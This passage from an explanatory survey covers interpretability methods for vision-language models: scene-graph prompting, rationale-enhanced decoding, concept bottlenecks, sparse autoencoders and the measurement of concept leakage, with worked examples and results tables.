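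Mitra and colleagues were responding to evidence that models treated a picture as a "bag of objects", recognising the objects but not how they fit together. They tested this on Winoground, where each puzzle has two images and two captions that swap objects or relations. The strictest score requires matching both pairs correctly. On that score, GPT-4V, then a leading model, rose from 33.5% to 43.3% with the scene graph. But it reached 41.0% when told only to think step by step, so most of the improvement didn't require a graph. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 17.3% without either, 19.8% with step-by-step reasoning and 22.3% with the graph.

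The prompt doesn't specify what should happen when the graph and the image disagree. Two recent systems handle this in opposite ways. In *Dive into the Scene* (2026), a separate network draws the graph, but the vision-language model is "the single source of truth" and can discard parts of the graph that don't fit. *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (2026) gives priority to the graph. The model first receives only the graph, as text, and must output "CANNOT ANSWER" if the graph is insufficient, in which case the program supplies the image as well. An answer from the first pass has the guarantee of a strict bottleneck, and a simple log could record which answers those are. However, the model itself judges whether the graph is sufficient. If it guesses "blue" for the colour of the plate instead of declining, the program never supplies the image.

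### Deriving Rationale-Enhanced Decoding

To keep the image from dominating the rationale, Rationale-Enhanced Decoding multiplies a prediction made from the image by one made from the rationale. Yamaguchi and colleagues derived this product as the solution to an optimisation problem.

Let π be the distribution from which the program will choose the next token. Yamaguchi and colleagues want π to favour tokens that are probable given the rationale r, without moving too far from the prediction based on the image x. They therefore maximise

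Σ_y π(y) log p(y | r, q) − β · KL( π ‖ p(· | x, q) )

The first term is the reward. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / p(y | x, q)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the image-based prediction p(y | x, q).

Both terms are averages over π, so they can go under one logarithm:

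−β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / ( p(y | x, q) · p(y | r, q)^(1/β) ) ]

The product in the denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all tokens, and let p̂ be the product divided by Z. The objective is then

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ p̂ )

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence can't be less than zero, so the maximum is at π = p̂. Writing λ for 1/β gives the decoding rule:

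p̂(y) = p(y | x, q) · p(y | r, q)^λ / Z

A lower penalty β for departing from the image-based prediction means a higher exponent λ on the rationale. With λ = 0, the rationale has no effect. As λ grows, the choice of token comes to depend almost entirely on the rationale, and the image affects only the choice between tokens that score equally under the rationale.

Suppose the breakfast photograph alone gives "bacon" a probability of 0.6 and "pancake" 0.4, while the triplets give "bacon" 0.2 and "pancake" 0.8. With λ = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "bacon" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "pancake". Dividing by their sum, 0.44, gives "pancake" a probability of 0.73. Other values of λ give:

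| λ | "pancake" | "bacon" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The answer switches at a λ of about 0.29. If the probabilities given the image had instead been 0.99 to 0.01 in favour of "bacon", the switch would require a λ of about 3.3. So with a fixed exponent, whether the rationale or the image determines a given token depends on how confident each prediction is.

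Yamaguchi and colleagues say their method provably grounds the output in the rationale. Their proof shows that the product is the best solution to the objective they chose. It doesn't show that the rationale determines the answer, and when λ is small enough, the rationale doesn't. They chose λ from five values between 0.1 and 10 by accuracy on held-out questions, so it reflects how useful the rationales were for getting answers right, not how far a reader should rely on them.

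The separation does have an advantage over a shared prompt. As with the product over triplets, each token's score is a sum, here of an image term and a rationale term. A reader could then see that "pancake" came from the triplets and "blue" from the image, although the image term would remain unexplained.

The method also improved accuracy. The table shows results on GQA, where the rationales were scene graphs.

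| Model | Image only | Graph added to the prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.3% | 44.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.9% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 65.2% | 60.4% | 65.9% |

Mitra and colleagues' prompt made three of these four newer models worse, in one case by 14 points. The product of the two distributions beat the image alone every time, but by only about one point for the two strongest models. How the distributions are combined also matters, since a weighted average scored 44.7% for Gemma-3-12B, below the image alone.

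### Radiology reports

A radiology report has to describe the location, extent and severity of the findings, which a short list of diagnoses can't convey. Two recent systems use named findings to guide a language model while still giving it access to visual detail.

*MCA-RG* (Xing, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds a bank of 67 pathology concepts and another of 51 anatomy concepts from the most frequent terms in a large collection of chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each concept. For every concept, a network uses the concept's text as a query to gather relevant features from the X-ray into one visual vector. The vectors are trained to indicate whether each pathology is present and whether each anatomical structure is healthy. A gate then scales each vector according to how the network's attention is spread over the image, since evenly spread attention suggests that the network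 found nothing in particular.

The language model receives the gated vectors themselves, without the general image features that other systems supply. Everything passes through 118 named slots, but the bottleneck isn't strict, because each slot holds a long vector that can contain much more than a yes-or-no judgement. The "pneumonia" vector may also encode where the opacity is, how dense it is, or something unrelated that helps with the wording. This is leakage in the sense used here, and the design depends on it, since a bare score for pneumonia wouldn't give the language model the location it needs to write "right lower lung".

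Xing and colleagues scored the generated reports by how well their diagnoses matched those in radiologists' reports. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.205 without the concept training to 0.335 with the full method when averaged over diagnoses. Averaged over reports, precision was 0.472 and recall 0.406, so the generated reports still missed more than half of the findings on average.

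Jin, Che and colleagues (2025), in *A Chain of Diagnosis Framework for Accurate and Explainable Radiology Report Generation*, use written findings instead. A language model first asks and answers its own questions about the X-ray, covering which diseases are present, where they are, how severe they are and what caused them. It then writes the report token by token:

r_t = f(X, D, r₁ … r_{t−1})

Here X is the image features, D the question-answer pairs and r the tokens of the report. On a large set of chest X-rays, the reports placed findings on the correct side of the body with an accuracy of 0.514, compared with 0.431 for the next best system. The two systems' F1 scores for identifying diseases were almost equal, at 0.479 and 0.476.

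The system also links each sentence of the report to the question-answer pairs that support it, so that a radiologist can check its basis. A separate text-matching network, trained independently of the report generator, makes these links by comparing meanings. Given 16 candidates, it ranks the right pair first 60% of the time. Even a perfect match would show only that a sentence agrees with a finding, because the network has no access to what the generator used. Jin and colleagues observed that the generator sometimes reports a correct location or severity that no question had asked about. They also say that the system will update the report if a radiologist corrects a finding. The system would write a new report, but X still contains the original evidence, so nothing in the design forces the new report to follow the correction.

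### Reasoning steps as training data

Concepts can also guide a generator during training, by shaping the examples it learns from. *WISE* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) turns concept scores into short written arguments and trains a vision-language model to produce similar ones.

A concept bottleneck for birds may score 312 attributes, far too many for a readable explanation. WISE selects a few of them with decision trees, which split a set of examples by one concept at a time. For each training image's correct label, a first tree finds a short series of typical concepts that separates that species from all the others. WISE keeps those present in the image. If images of other species share them, a second tree adds further concepts that are present, and if some species are still possible, a third tree rules them out by concepts that are absent. A template turns the result into sentences,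 which might describe a bird with a red crown and a short bill and rule out a similar species because the bird has no wing bars.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-7B in two stages, first on simple questions about single concepts and then on the full arguments. At test time the model receives only the image and the question, and writes the argument and the label. Across eight datasets, 87.8% of the concepts in its arguments agreed with experts' annotations, compared with 50.8% when the model reasoned step by step without this training. This measures the accuracy of the stated concepts, though they call it interpretability.

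*SceneAlign* (2026) likewise uses known answers to write training examples. To produce good reasoning, it gives a model the image, the scene graph, the question and the correct answer, and prompts it to write the steps in between. In both methods, the training text justifies an answer already known to be correct. A model can learn to write such justifications without learning to use them to reach its answers.

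Jiang and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that the model doesn't rely only on the concepts it names. Training on labels alone gave an average accuracy of 82.0%, and adding the arguments raised it only to 82.7%. On the bird photographs, the model used about seven concepts per image, and roughly a third of them disagreed with the annotations. It still picked the correct species out of 200 in 83.7% of cases, which would be hard to do from those concepts alone.

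## The case for finding the concepts inside an existing model

Jiang and colleagues trained a bird model that probably uses information it doesn't include in its text. That information has to be somewhere in the vectors the network computes between the image and the answer, and supporters of a third view look for the concepts there.

Proponents argue that a list of concepts from any other source may have little to do with the network. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts that language models had proposed for classifying photographs of skin lesions, including "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. A network's own vectors can't contain information of that kind, because the network computed them from images. They may also contain useful distinctions that nobody thought to list. In MIT's *Improving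 AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), Andreas Hotho, a data scientist at the University of Würzburg who took no part in the work, called the approach "a path toward explanations that are more faithful to the model".

The other argument is that finding concepts in a finished model need not reduce its performance. A developer who builds a concept layer into a model has to accept any accuracy lost as a result, whereas someone can analyse a finished model's vectors without changing its output. If the concepts replace the original vectors, the loss depends on how closely the concepts can reconstruct those vectors, which a researcher can measure.

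Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026, *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*). Under this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of a network's vectors, and each vector is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

### Twenty concepts for "dog"

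Parekh and colleagues applied this idea to image captioning with a method called CoX-LMM, which handles one word at a time. For "dog", they collect images whose model-written and human-written captions both contain the word. From each image they take one vector from a late layer of the language model, at the position where the model is about to write "dog". This vector combines information from the image and the caption so far.

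They place these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H and split it into two smaller matrices:

H ≈ UA

Each column of U is a direction that they treat as a concept, and there are 20 of them. Each column of A holds the activations for one image, meaning the amount of each concept in its vector. A program finds both matrices by minimising

‖H − UA‖² + λ Σ |a|

where the sum runs over all the activations a in A. No activation may be negative, so concepts can add to a vector but not cancel each other by subtraction. No direction may be longer than 1, because otherwise the program could escape the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

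Suppose the vectors had only three numbers and the dictionary only two concepts, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "brown" and u₂ = (0, 0, 1) for "running". One photograph of a dog gives h = (1.6, 1.3, 1.0). Without the penalty, the best activations are 2 and 1:

2u₁ + 1u₂ = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)

This leaves (0.4, −0.3, 0), which is at right angles to both concepts, so no mixture of them can reduce it further. With λ = 1, the value Parekh and colleagues used, the best activations become 1.5 and 0.5. The squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.75, but the activations now sum to 2 instead of 3, so the total of error and penalty falls from 3.25 to 2.75. In this example the penalty lowers each activation by 0.5 and would remove any concept that started below 0.5, which is how each image ends up with only a few active concepts.

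To name the directions, Parekh and colleagues apply the language model's output layer to each one, which gives a score for every token. They take the 15 highest-scoring tokens and drop function words, very short words and anything that isn't English. They also show the five images with the highest activations. One of the "dog" concepts stood for hot dogs, and others stood for black fur, brown fur, long hair, puppies, running, groups of animals, and dogs together with cats.

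The matrix can also be split with K-means clustering, which assigns each image to a single concept, or with principal component analysis. With K-means, two "dog" concepts shared about half their words on average, compared with 9% for the method above. Principal component analysis gave almost no overlap, but its words matched new images less well. In layers before about the 20th of the language model's 32, the words fitted the images no better than random words.

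Parekh and colleagues say they want to understand the model's vectors, not to explain its output. Explaining why the model wrote "dog" would also require estimating how much each concept contributed to that choice. Their selection of images leaves out every case in which the model wrote "dog" but no human caption mentioned one, and those are the cases someone investigating hallucination would want to see.

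### Sparse autoencoders

A separate dictionary for every word is impractical for a model that can write about anything. Researchers who want a single dictionary usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each vector using a few active units from a long list.

The list is usually longer than the vector itself. Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting their directions overlap. For an internal vector h, the autoencoder computes

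a = ReLU( W(h − b) + c )

ĥ = Ua + b

The first line turns the vector into unit activations a, none of them negative, and the second rebuilds the vector from them. The columns of U are the dictionary again, and training adjusts U, W, b and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ

This is nearly the same objective as for the "dog" matrix. But an autoencoder computes the activations with a fixed formula instead of solving a new minimisation problem for each vector, so it can process billions of vectors. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

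*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why both terms are necessary. The first stops the autoencoder from producing sparse codes that lose the content of the vector, and the second stops it from spreading every vector over many small activations. Neither term measures whether people can understand the units, so a low loss doesn't show that they can. Training also cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. If every pancake in the training images had butter on it, the autoencoder could use one unit for both, and a reader could not tell which one the unit stood for.

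The units start without names. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names them using CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Because CLIP puts images and words in the same space, a program can compare each unit's column of U with the vectors of many words and use the closest word as the name.

### Concepts for each patch of an image

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses this naming method in a system that can also write captions. It decomposes each image patch separately, so a person can see where a concept is active.

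CLIP's encoder divides an image into 196 patches and represents each as a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors are noisy, so the system smooths them by pooling those from patches that belong together. A small added layer, trained to imitate the groupings of another image network, DINO, determines which patches belong together. A sparse autoencoder then represents each smoothed vector using an average of 12 of its 8,192 units.

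The units are in a fixed order, in six groups that grow from about 65 units to more than 4,400. During training, the program rebuilds each vector six times, first from the opening group alone, then from the first two groups, and so on, and adds up the errors:

Σⱼ ‖h − ĥⱼ‖²

Here ĥⱼ is the vector rebuilt from the first j groups. Training pushes the first 65 units to rebuild the vector as accurately as possible on their own, so they come to represent broad categories, and later units add detail. Researchers call this a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the nested Russian dolls.

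To find out which details belong to which categories, Wittenmayer and colleagues measure how often units are active on the same patch. For units i and j, they compute

C(i, j) = (total activation of j on patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j on all patches)

If C(i, j) is at least 0.75, i becomes a parent of j. Suppose "sailboat" is active on three patches with strengths 5, 3 and 2, and "ship" is also active on the first two. Then C(ship, sailboat) is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8, so "ship" is a parent of "sailboat". C(sailboat, ship) will be low if "ship" is also active on many ferries and tankers. Counting patches instead of whole images keeps "field" from becoming a parent of "cow" merely because cows often stand in fields. Wittenmayer and colleagues inspected the results and chose the lowest threshold that avoided spurious children.

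A late unit holds only what its parents leave out, so the word closest to its direction alone can be irrelevant. For the unit for baked potatoes, that word was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' directions before looking for the closest word, weighting each parent by how active it is when the child is most active. Adding the parent "potatoes" changed the name to "baked potato". They also added concrete words, multi-word expressions and terms from web captions to the vocabulary. The procedure still gives every unit the closest available word, however poor the match.

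For captioning, a small network converts the 196 rebuilt vectors into inputs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The language model never receives the original vectors, and Wittenmayer and colleagues report captions about as good as those from a version that does. The architecture is a strict bottleneck, but each image has about 2,350 active values, each an exact decimal attached to a position, which leaves a lot of room for leakage. The researchers also trained the captioning system on the rebuilt vectors, so the concepts describe a new captioner built on CLIP rather than one already in use.

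### Removing units and adding chosen concepts

An autoencoder learns whatever features help rebuild the vectors, and these may not include the concepts a user cares about. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) keep the useful units, delete the rest and add concepts from a list. They test this on LLaVA, an existing vision-language model, by decomposing the vectors of its image encoder.

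They start with 65,536 units and score each for interpretability and steerability. To score interpretability, they record the unit's activations over a large set of images and use CLIP to measure how similar each candidate concept's name is to each image. The unit gets the name whose similarities across the images best match its activations, and the closeness of that match is the score. To score steerability, they give LLaVA a blank white image, set the unit to a high value and ask for one word describing the picture. The closer that word is in meaning to the unit's name, the higher the score. Fewer than a fifth of the units were above average on both.

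Kulkarni and colleagues add the two scores, keep the best 30,000 units and freeze them. They then take a list of concepts supplied by the user, remove those the remaining units already cover, and create one new unit for each of the others. The rebuilt vector becomes

ĥ = U′a′ + b + Q · top₅(s), where s = P(h − b)

U′ is the dictionary of the kept units, and a′ contains their activations. P computes a score for each new concept, top₅ keeps the five highest, and Q turns them back into a vector.

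Training alternates between three losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between h and ĥ. It updates both P and Q, which have to recover what the deleted units contributed.
- The interpretability loss updates only P. It compares each concept's scores over a batch of images with the scores a separate CLIP model gives the same images. The program cubes both sets of scores first, so the images that match most strongly have the most influence.
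- The steerability loss updates only Q. It passes the rebuilt vector through P again and requires the resulting scores to match CLIP's too. Changing a concept should then change the rebuilt vector in a way that P can recognise.

The new units reproduce another network's predictions of what is in the image, and LLaVA may never have used those concepts before. Users get the concepts they asked for, but the claim that the concepts are the model's own is weaker.

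### Decoding a vector without a dictionary

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reads words from a model's vectors without training anything. The simplest way to do this is to apply the output layer directly to a vector from an earlier layer, as Parekh and colleagues did with their directions. This works poorly in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in the form the output layer takes as input.

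iLens sends the vector through the model's remaining layers first. Normally each layer contains an attention step, in which every position can draw on the vectors at other positions. If that step ran as usual, a word decoded from a patch of plate might really have come from the patch of pancake beside it. iLens blocks all of these connections except the one from the position to itself. It also reduces the effect of the last fifth of the layers, which tend to turn a vector towards predicting the next word. With the model and settings fixed, the decoded words then depend on the chosen vector and nothing else.

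Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on labelled images. They counted a concept as found in a layer if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for at least one patch of the labelled region. The table shows the share of concepts found in Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over its layers.

| Type of concept | Output layer applied directly | iLens |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 38.8% | 77.1% |
| Attributes | 13.9% | 40.4% |
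| Non-spatial relations | 9.6% | 18.9% |

The criterion is generous because a large object covers many patches and each patch gets ten guesses. The average probability of the correct token was 11% for objects and under 1% for relations. "On" and "near" are spatial, so the last row doesn't cover the relations in the breakfast triplets. The method also decodes single tokens, and finding a relation's name at some patch doesn't identify its subject and object.

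The remaining layers also contribute knowledge. If iLens decodes "syrup" from a patch of pancake, the vector may contain evidence of syrup, or the later layers may have added it because syrup is commonly associated with pancakes. Blocking the other positions rules out their influence but can't show which of these explanations is right. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the model uses the concept when it writes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues test that separately by editing the vectors.

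### A new bottleneck made from old features

De Santis and colleagues developed a method, partly at MIT, that starts with a sparse autoencoder and later discards it. They train the autoencoder on an image classifier's vectors and delete units that are almost never active. For each remaining unit, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. They choose half of the second group to look similar to the first, which helps GPT-4.1 pick out fine details. They instruct it to write a short name for the unit without using the name of a class. A program then merges names that mean nearly the same thing.

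*Discover-then-Name* uses the named units directly as the concept layer. De Santis and colleagues do not, because they consider a name "only a hypothesis" about what a unit responds to. They have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, then train a new concept layer on those labels, with the original classifier's vectors as input. They also train a final linear layer to predict the class from the concepts. The labels tie the new layer's outputs to the meanings of their names, at least as GPT-4.1 applies those names.

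The method outputs class labels and doesn't yet produce text. Its accuracy is close to that of the original classifier. The new model identified 73.7% of birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original, when an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of each class's score. De Santis acknowledges in MIT's account that uninterpretable models still do better.

Some of that accuracy comes from leakage. De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure with meaningless names such as "bird pizza", which GPT-4.1 still marked as present or absent. The real names gave better accuracy with three to five concepts per decision, but the meaningless ones did about as well with ten or more. The result is also a new classifier, so its concepts explain its own decisions but not why the original chose differently when the two disagree.

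### The part that no concept covers

Every dictionary leaves something out. The difference between a vector and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error, or residual:

e = h − ĥ

For the brown, running dog with λ = 1, the residual is (0.7, 0.1, 0.5), and its squared length is about 14% of the original vector's. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the residual, which researchers sometimes call "dark matter", can contain information that doesn't fit a sparse sum of directions, as well as errors from imperfect training. Units that are never active make the residual larger because they take up places in the dictionary without contributing anything.

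In *CFM*, the rebuilt vectors account for about 73% of the variation in the originals, leaving a residual of about 27%. Allowing more active units reduces the residual but gives people more to read. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the residual for the image encoder of SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, fell from 0.34 with 32 active units to 0.24 with 128. The matching text encoder had a residual of 0.21 with 32 units, so in this model images were harder to decompose than text.

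A better dictionary could capture some of what is missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general dictionaries for a text model with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The general ones missed more structure that a linear dictionary could have represented. The specialised ones left a smaller residual, but more of it was nonlinear, and adding more directions to the dictionary may not capture that part.

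The residual's effect on the output has to be measured separately from its size. De Santis and colleagues did this by putting rebuilt vectors into the original bird classifier. The classifier kept about 98% of its accuracy, but only 89% of its performance on a measure based on the probabilities it gave the correct species. The residual mostly affected the classifier's confidence rather than the species it predicted. In a text generator, similar shifts in probability could change the result at any token.

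Parekh et al. leave the residual in the model. The captioner still uses its original vectors, so its behaviour doesn't change, but the residual can influence the caption without appearing among the concepts. Wittenmayer et al. and Kulkarni et al. discard the residual and pass only the rebuilt vectors to the language model. The residual then can't affect the text, but the text comes from an altered model. With an imperfect dictionary, the two arguments for this view therefore conflict, because keeping the model exactly as it was leaves part of its information unexplained.

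De Santis and colleagues discard the autoencoder, so its residual doesn't limit their final model. The new concept layer reads the complete original vector, and information that the dictionary missed can leak through this layer to the classifier. Because iLens doesn't rebuild the vector, it provides no measure of how much its decoded words leave out.

Peirone and colleagues start from a fixed vocabulary because names given to units after training may be too broad. Their system represents an image as a weighted sum of word vectors, then rotates the sum towards the space of image vectors. It is trained to keep each rebuilt vector closer to its own original than to any other image's, and to roughly preserve the similarities between images. They chose this looser goal over exact reconstruction because image and text vectors are arranged differently even in a shared space, so sums of word vectors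 can't fully reproduce an image vector.

Even the part that a dictionary does rebuild may depend on units nobody can interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues switched off the units of their original autoencoder one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Switching off units with low interpretability scores worsened it roughly three to eleven times as much as switching off those with high scores. A figure such as the 73% in *CFM* includes every active unit, whether or not its name fits.

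## The sceptical case: why a named layer can mislead

In Kulkarni and colleagues' original autoencoder, the units with the poorest names contributed the most to rebuilding the image vectors. Sceptics think named layers often have such faults, most of them harder to see. A concept's value may carry information that its name leaves out, or the model may produce an answer first and then select concepts that fit it. The language model may add details that don't come from the concepts. A layer can even learn the wrong meanings for its names while every answer is correct.

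### Two scores that carry a third fact

Suppose a model has only two concepts, "plate" and "fork", and must decide whether a breakfast photograph comes from a café or a home. Every photograph contains both objects, so the true values are always 1 and 1 and say nothing about the place. The trained model produces these scores:

| Photograph | "plate" | "fork" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
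| Home | 0.91 | 0.97 | −0.06 |

If the final layer multiplies the difference by 100 and applies the function σ, the probability of "café" is 0.998 for the first photograph and 0.002 for the second. A reader who checks the concepts will find nothing wrong, since both objects are there and both scores are close to 1. But if the reader corrects the scores to exactly 1, the difference becomes zero and the probability of "café" is 0.5 for both photographs.

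Training favours such patterns because they reduce the error on the label and hardly increase the error on the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover, so training can encode that information in the value for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's information about the spread.

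### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about a label y, and it equals one bit if the label has two equally likely values. The mutual information I(c; y) is the average number of bits by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty.

Their concepts-task leakage score asks how much more a learned concept value ĉ reveals about the label than the true value c does:

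CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

In the café example, the true value of "plate" reveals nothing and the learned value reveals everything, so the score is 1, the maximum. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

One of their artificial tasks has two concepts, and the label is 1 if at least one is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the true value of either concept alone then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. Now suppose the learned score for concept 1 is 0.9 when concept 1 is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is, and 0.1 when neither is. A cut-off of 0.5 always classifies concept 1 correctly, but the score also determines the label, so its concepts-task leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the score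 for concept 2 follows the same pattern, the interconcept leakage is 0.67, although the true concepts are independent.

To test whether these measures predict how a model responds to interventions, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept values with the true ones and compared its accuracy with that of a final layer trained on true values from the start. Two of their models, trained on images of simple solids, identified every concept and label correctly. After the replacement, one was as accurate as the final layer trained on true values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model, which had been trained with a tenth as much weight on concepts.

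Across eight test settings, the correlation between this shortfall and leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the interconcept score. The 0.49 correlation, from photographs of skin lesions, leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. A model that does well under interventions may still leak. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector and are trained with interventions, can respond better to interventions when they leak more.

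Parisini and colleagues found four causes of leakage. The first is too little weight on the concepts during training, although raising the weight never eliminated leakage. The second is a concept value that can hold more information than its annotation, such as a decimal or a vector where the annotation is yes or no. The third is an incomplete set of concepts. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the remaining ones took on the missing information. The fourth is a final layer too simple to compute the label from the true concepts. Engineers often choose a linear final layer because people can read its weights, but when the task was not linear, this choice increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

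### Random concepts

Leakage can occur even when the concept layer is untrained. Suppose a backbone's vector has two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are the arbitrary combinations 2a + b and a − b. If their values are 11 and −2, then a must be 3 and b must be 5. A classifier that receives these meaningless values can therefore recover the original vector and work as if there were no concept layer.

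Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Let the backbone's vector have d numbers and the concept layer k random combinations of them. A linear classifier built on the combinations can imitate any linear classifier w built on the original vector, with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, and with no error once k reaches d. Here λ_max is the largest variance of the vectors in any direction. Adding concepts therefore makes a meaningless layer more accurate.

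One remedy is to limit how many concepts the final layer uses for each class. The table shows accuracy on birds with five concepts per class on average. The label-free method takes its concept names from a language model, while VLG-CBM also requires an object detector to find each concept in the training images.

| Concepts | CLIP backbone | ResNet-18 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4% | 68.9% |
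| Label-free | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP, the limit reveals the weakness of random concepts. With ResNet-18, random concepts still beat an established method with real names by 15 points, so a short list is not a dependable safeguard. Showing readers only the top of a long list is worse. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five strongest concepts for each class in three earlier methods, between 49% and 98% of the decisions changed.

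Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concept layer more directly in a June 2026 study of post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to an already trained backbone. They used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. After training each model, they replaced its final classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

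| Source of the concept training | Concepts correct | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier's accuracy is almost the same in every row, so it does not reveal the failures in the last three. In the last row, guessing would score about 3%. The detector rarely recognised the attributes of these unfamiliar shapes. Its concept accuracy is still 85%, probably because most attributes are absent from any one picture, so "absent" is usually the correct answer.

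Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but errors that depend on the image's content don't average out. If a labelling model marks a boat as present whenever it detects water, the concept layer will learn to do the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this as a separate fault from leakage, since a layer can predict its concepts wrongly without carrying any extra information.

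### Discrete codes, separate training and censored captions

The most direct way to stop leakage is to round the concept values to 0 or 1. In the café example, all four scores become 1 and the hidden difference disappears. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores of about zero in models that combined rounding with independent training, in which the final classifier never adapts to the predicted concepts. However, such a model cannot make up for missing concepts. A classifier trained on the true values of the bird attributes reached 83.6% when a large share of the attributes was removed, compared with 100% for the full set.

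Training the two stages separately is not enough by itself, because a classifier trained on the first stage's predicted scores can still pick up patterns in them. Srivastava and colleagues' random layer is an extreme case, because the classifier exploits it even though the layer stays fixed during training.

A richer discrete layer can avoid most of the loss in accuracy. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 concepts from a dictionary of 1,024. It assigns every location to one of the chosen concepts and adds a discrete code for how that concept looks, such as the type of a wheel. A decoder then rebuilds the backbone's summary of the image from these codes alone. Accuracy on ImageNet was 83.2% with the rebuilt summaries and 83.4% with the originals.

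These codes can still hold a lot of hidden information. Choosing 16 concepts out of 1,024 can convey about 116 bits, before counting the locations and appearance codes, while identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires only 10. Training also pushes the codes to preserve whatever the backbone's summary contains. The system learns its concepts without language, so they have no names, and a value can't yet convey more than its name implies. Anyone who named a unit "wheel" would have to check how much else it conveyed. Pardyl and colleagues do offer evidence that the units are meaningful, including tests in which the units matched the same part across images more consistently than concepts grounded in language.

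Captions are also discrete, and Cagliyan and colleagues remove the class names from theirs, but characteristic phrases can still reveal the species. Eight yes-or-no choices of wording can distinguish 200 species, and the text classifier can learn such patterns because it trains on the captioning model's own output. The paper's claim that the design is free of leakage therefore holds for image vectors, which never reach the classifier, but is too strong for the captions. A leak in a caption at least consists of words a person can read, unlike a numerical difference such as 0.97 versus 0.91.

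### From classifiers to generated text

All these leakage results come from classifiers, and they apply best to text generators that train a decoder on the concept values. The captioning system in *CFM* uses thousands of exact decimals, and the radiology system of Xing and colleagues uses a long vector for each finding. Both representations can carry extra information, and both systems have a decoder that can learn to use it. Missing concepts are also likely to be a bigger problem for text generators than for classifiers, because writing a paragraph takes more information than choosing a label.

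The results apply less well to Yamaguchi and Nishida's triplets. Their second stage is a language model that reads the triplets as ordinary words and was not trained on the first stage's output, so it had little chance to learn a private code. The two leakage scores are also hard to apply here, because they need a single label y, which a free sentence doesn't have, and because Parisini and colleagues warn that their estimates are not comparable between single numbers and long vectors.

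### An answer settled in advance

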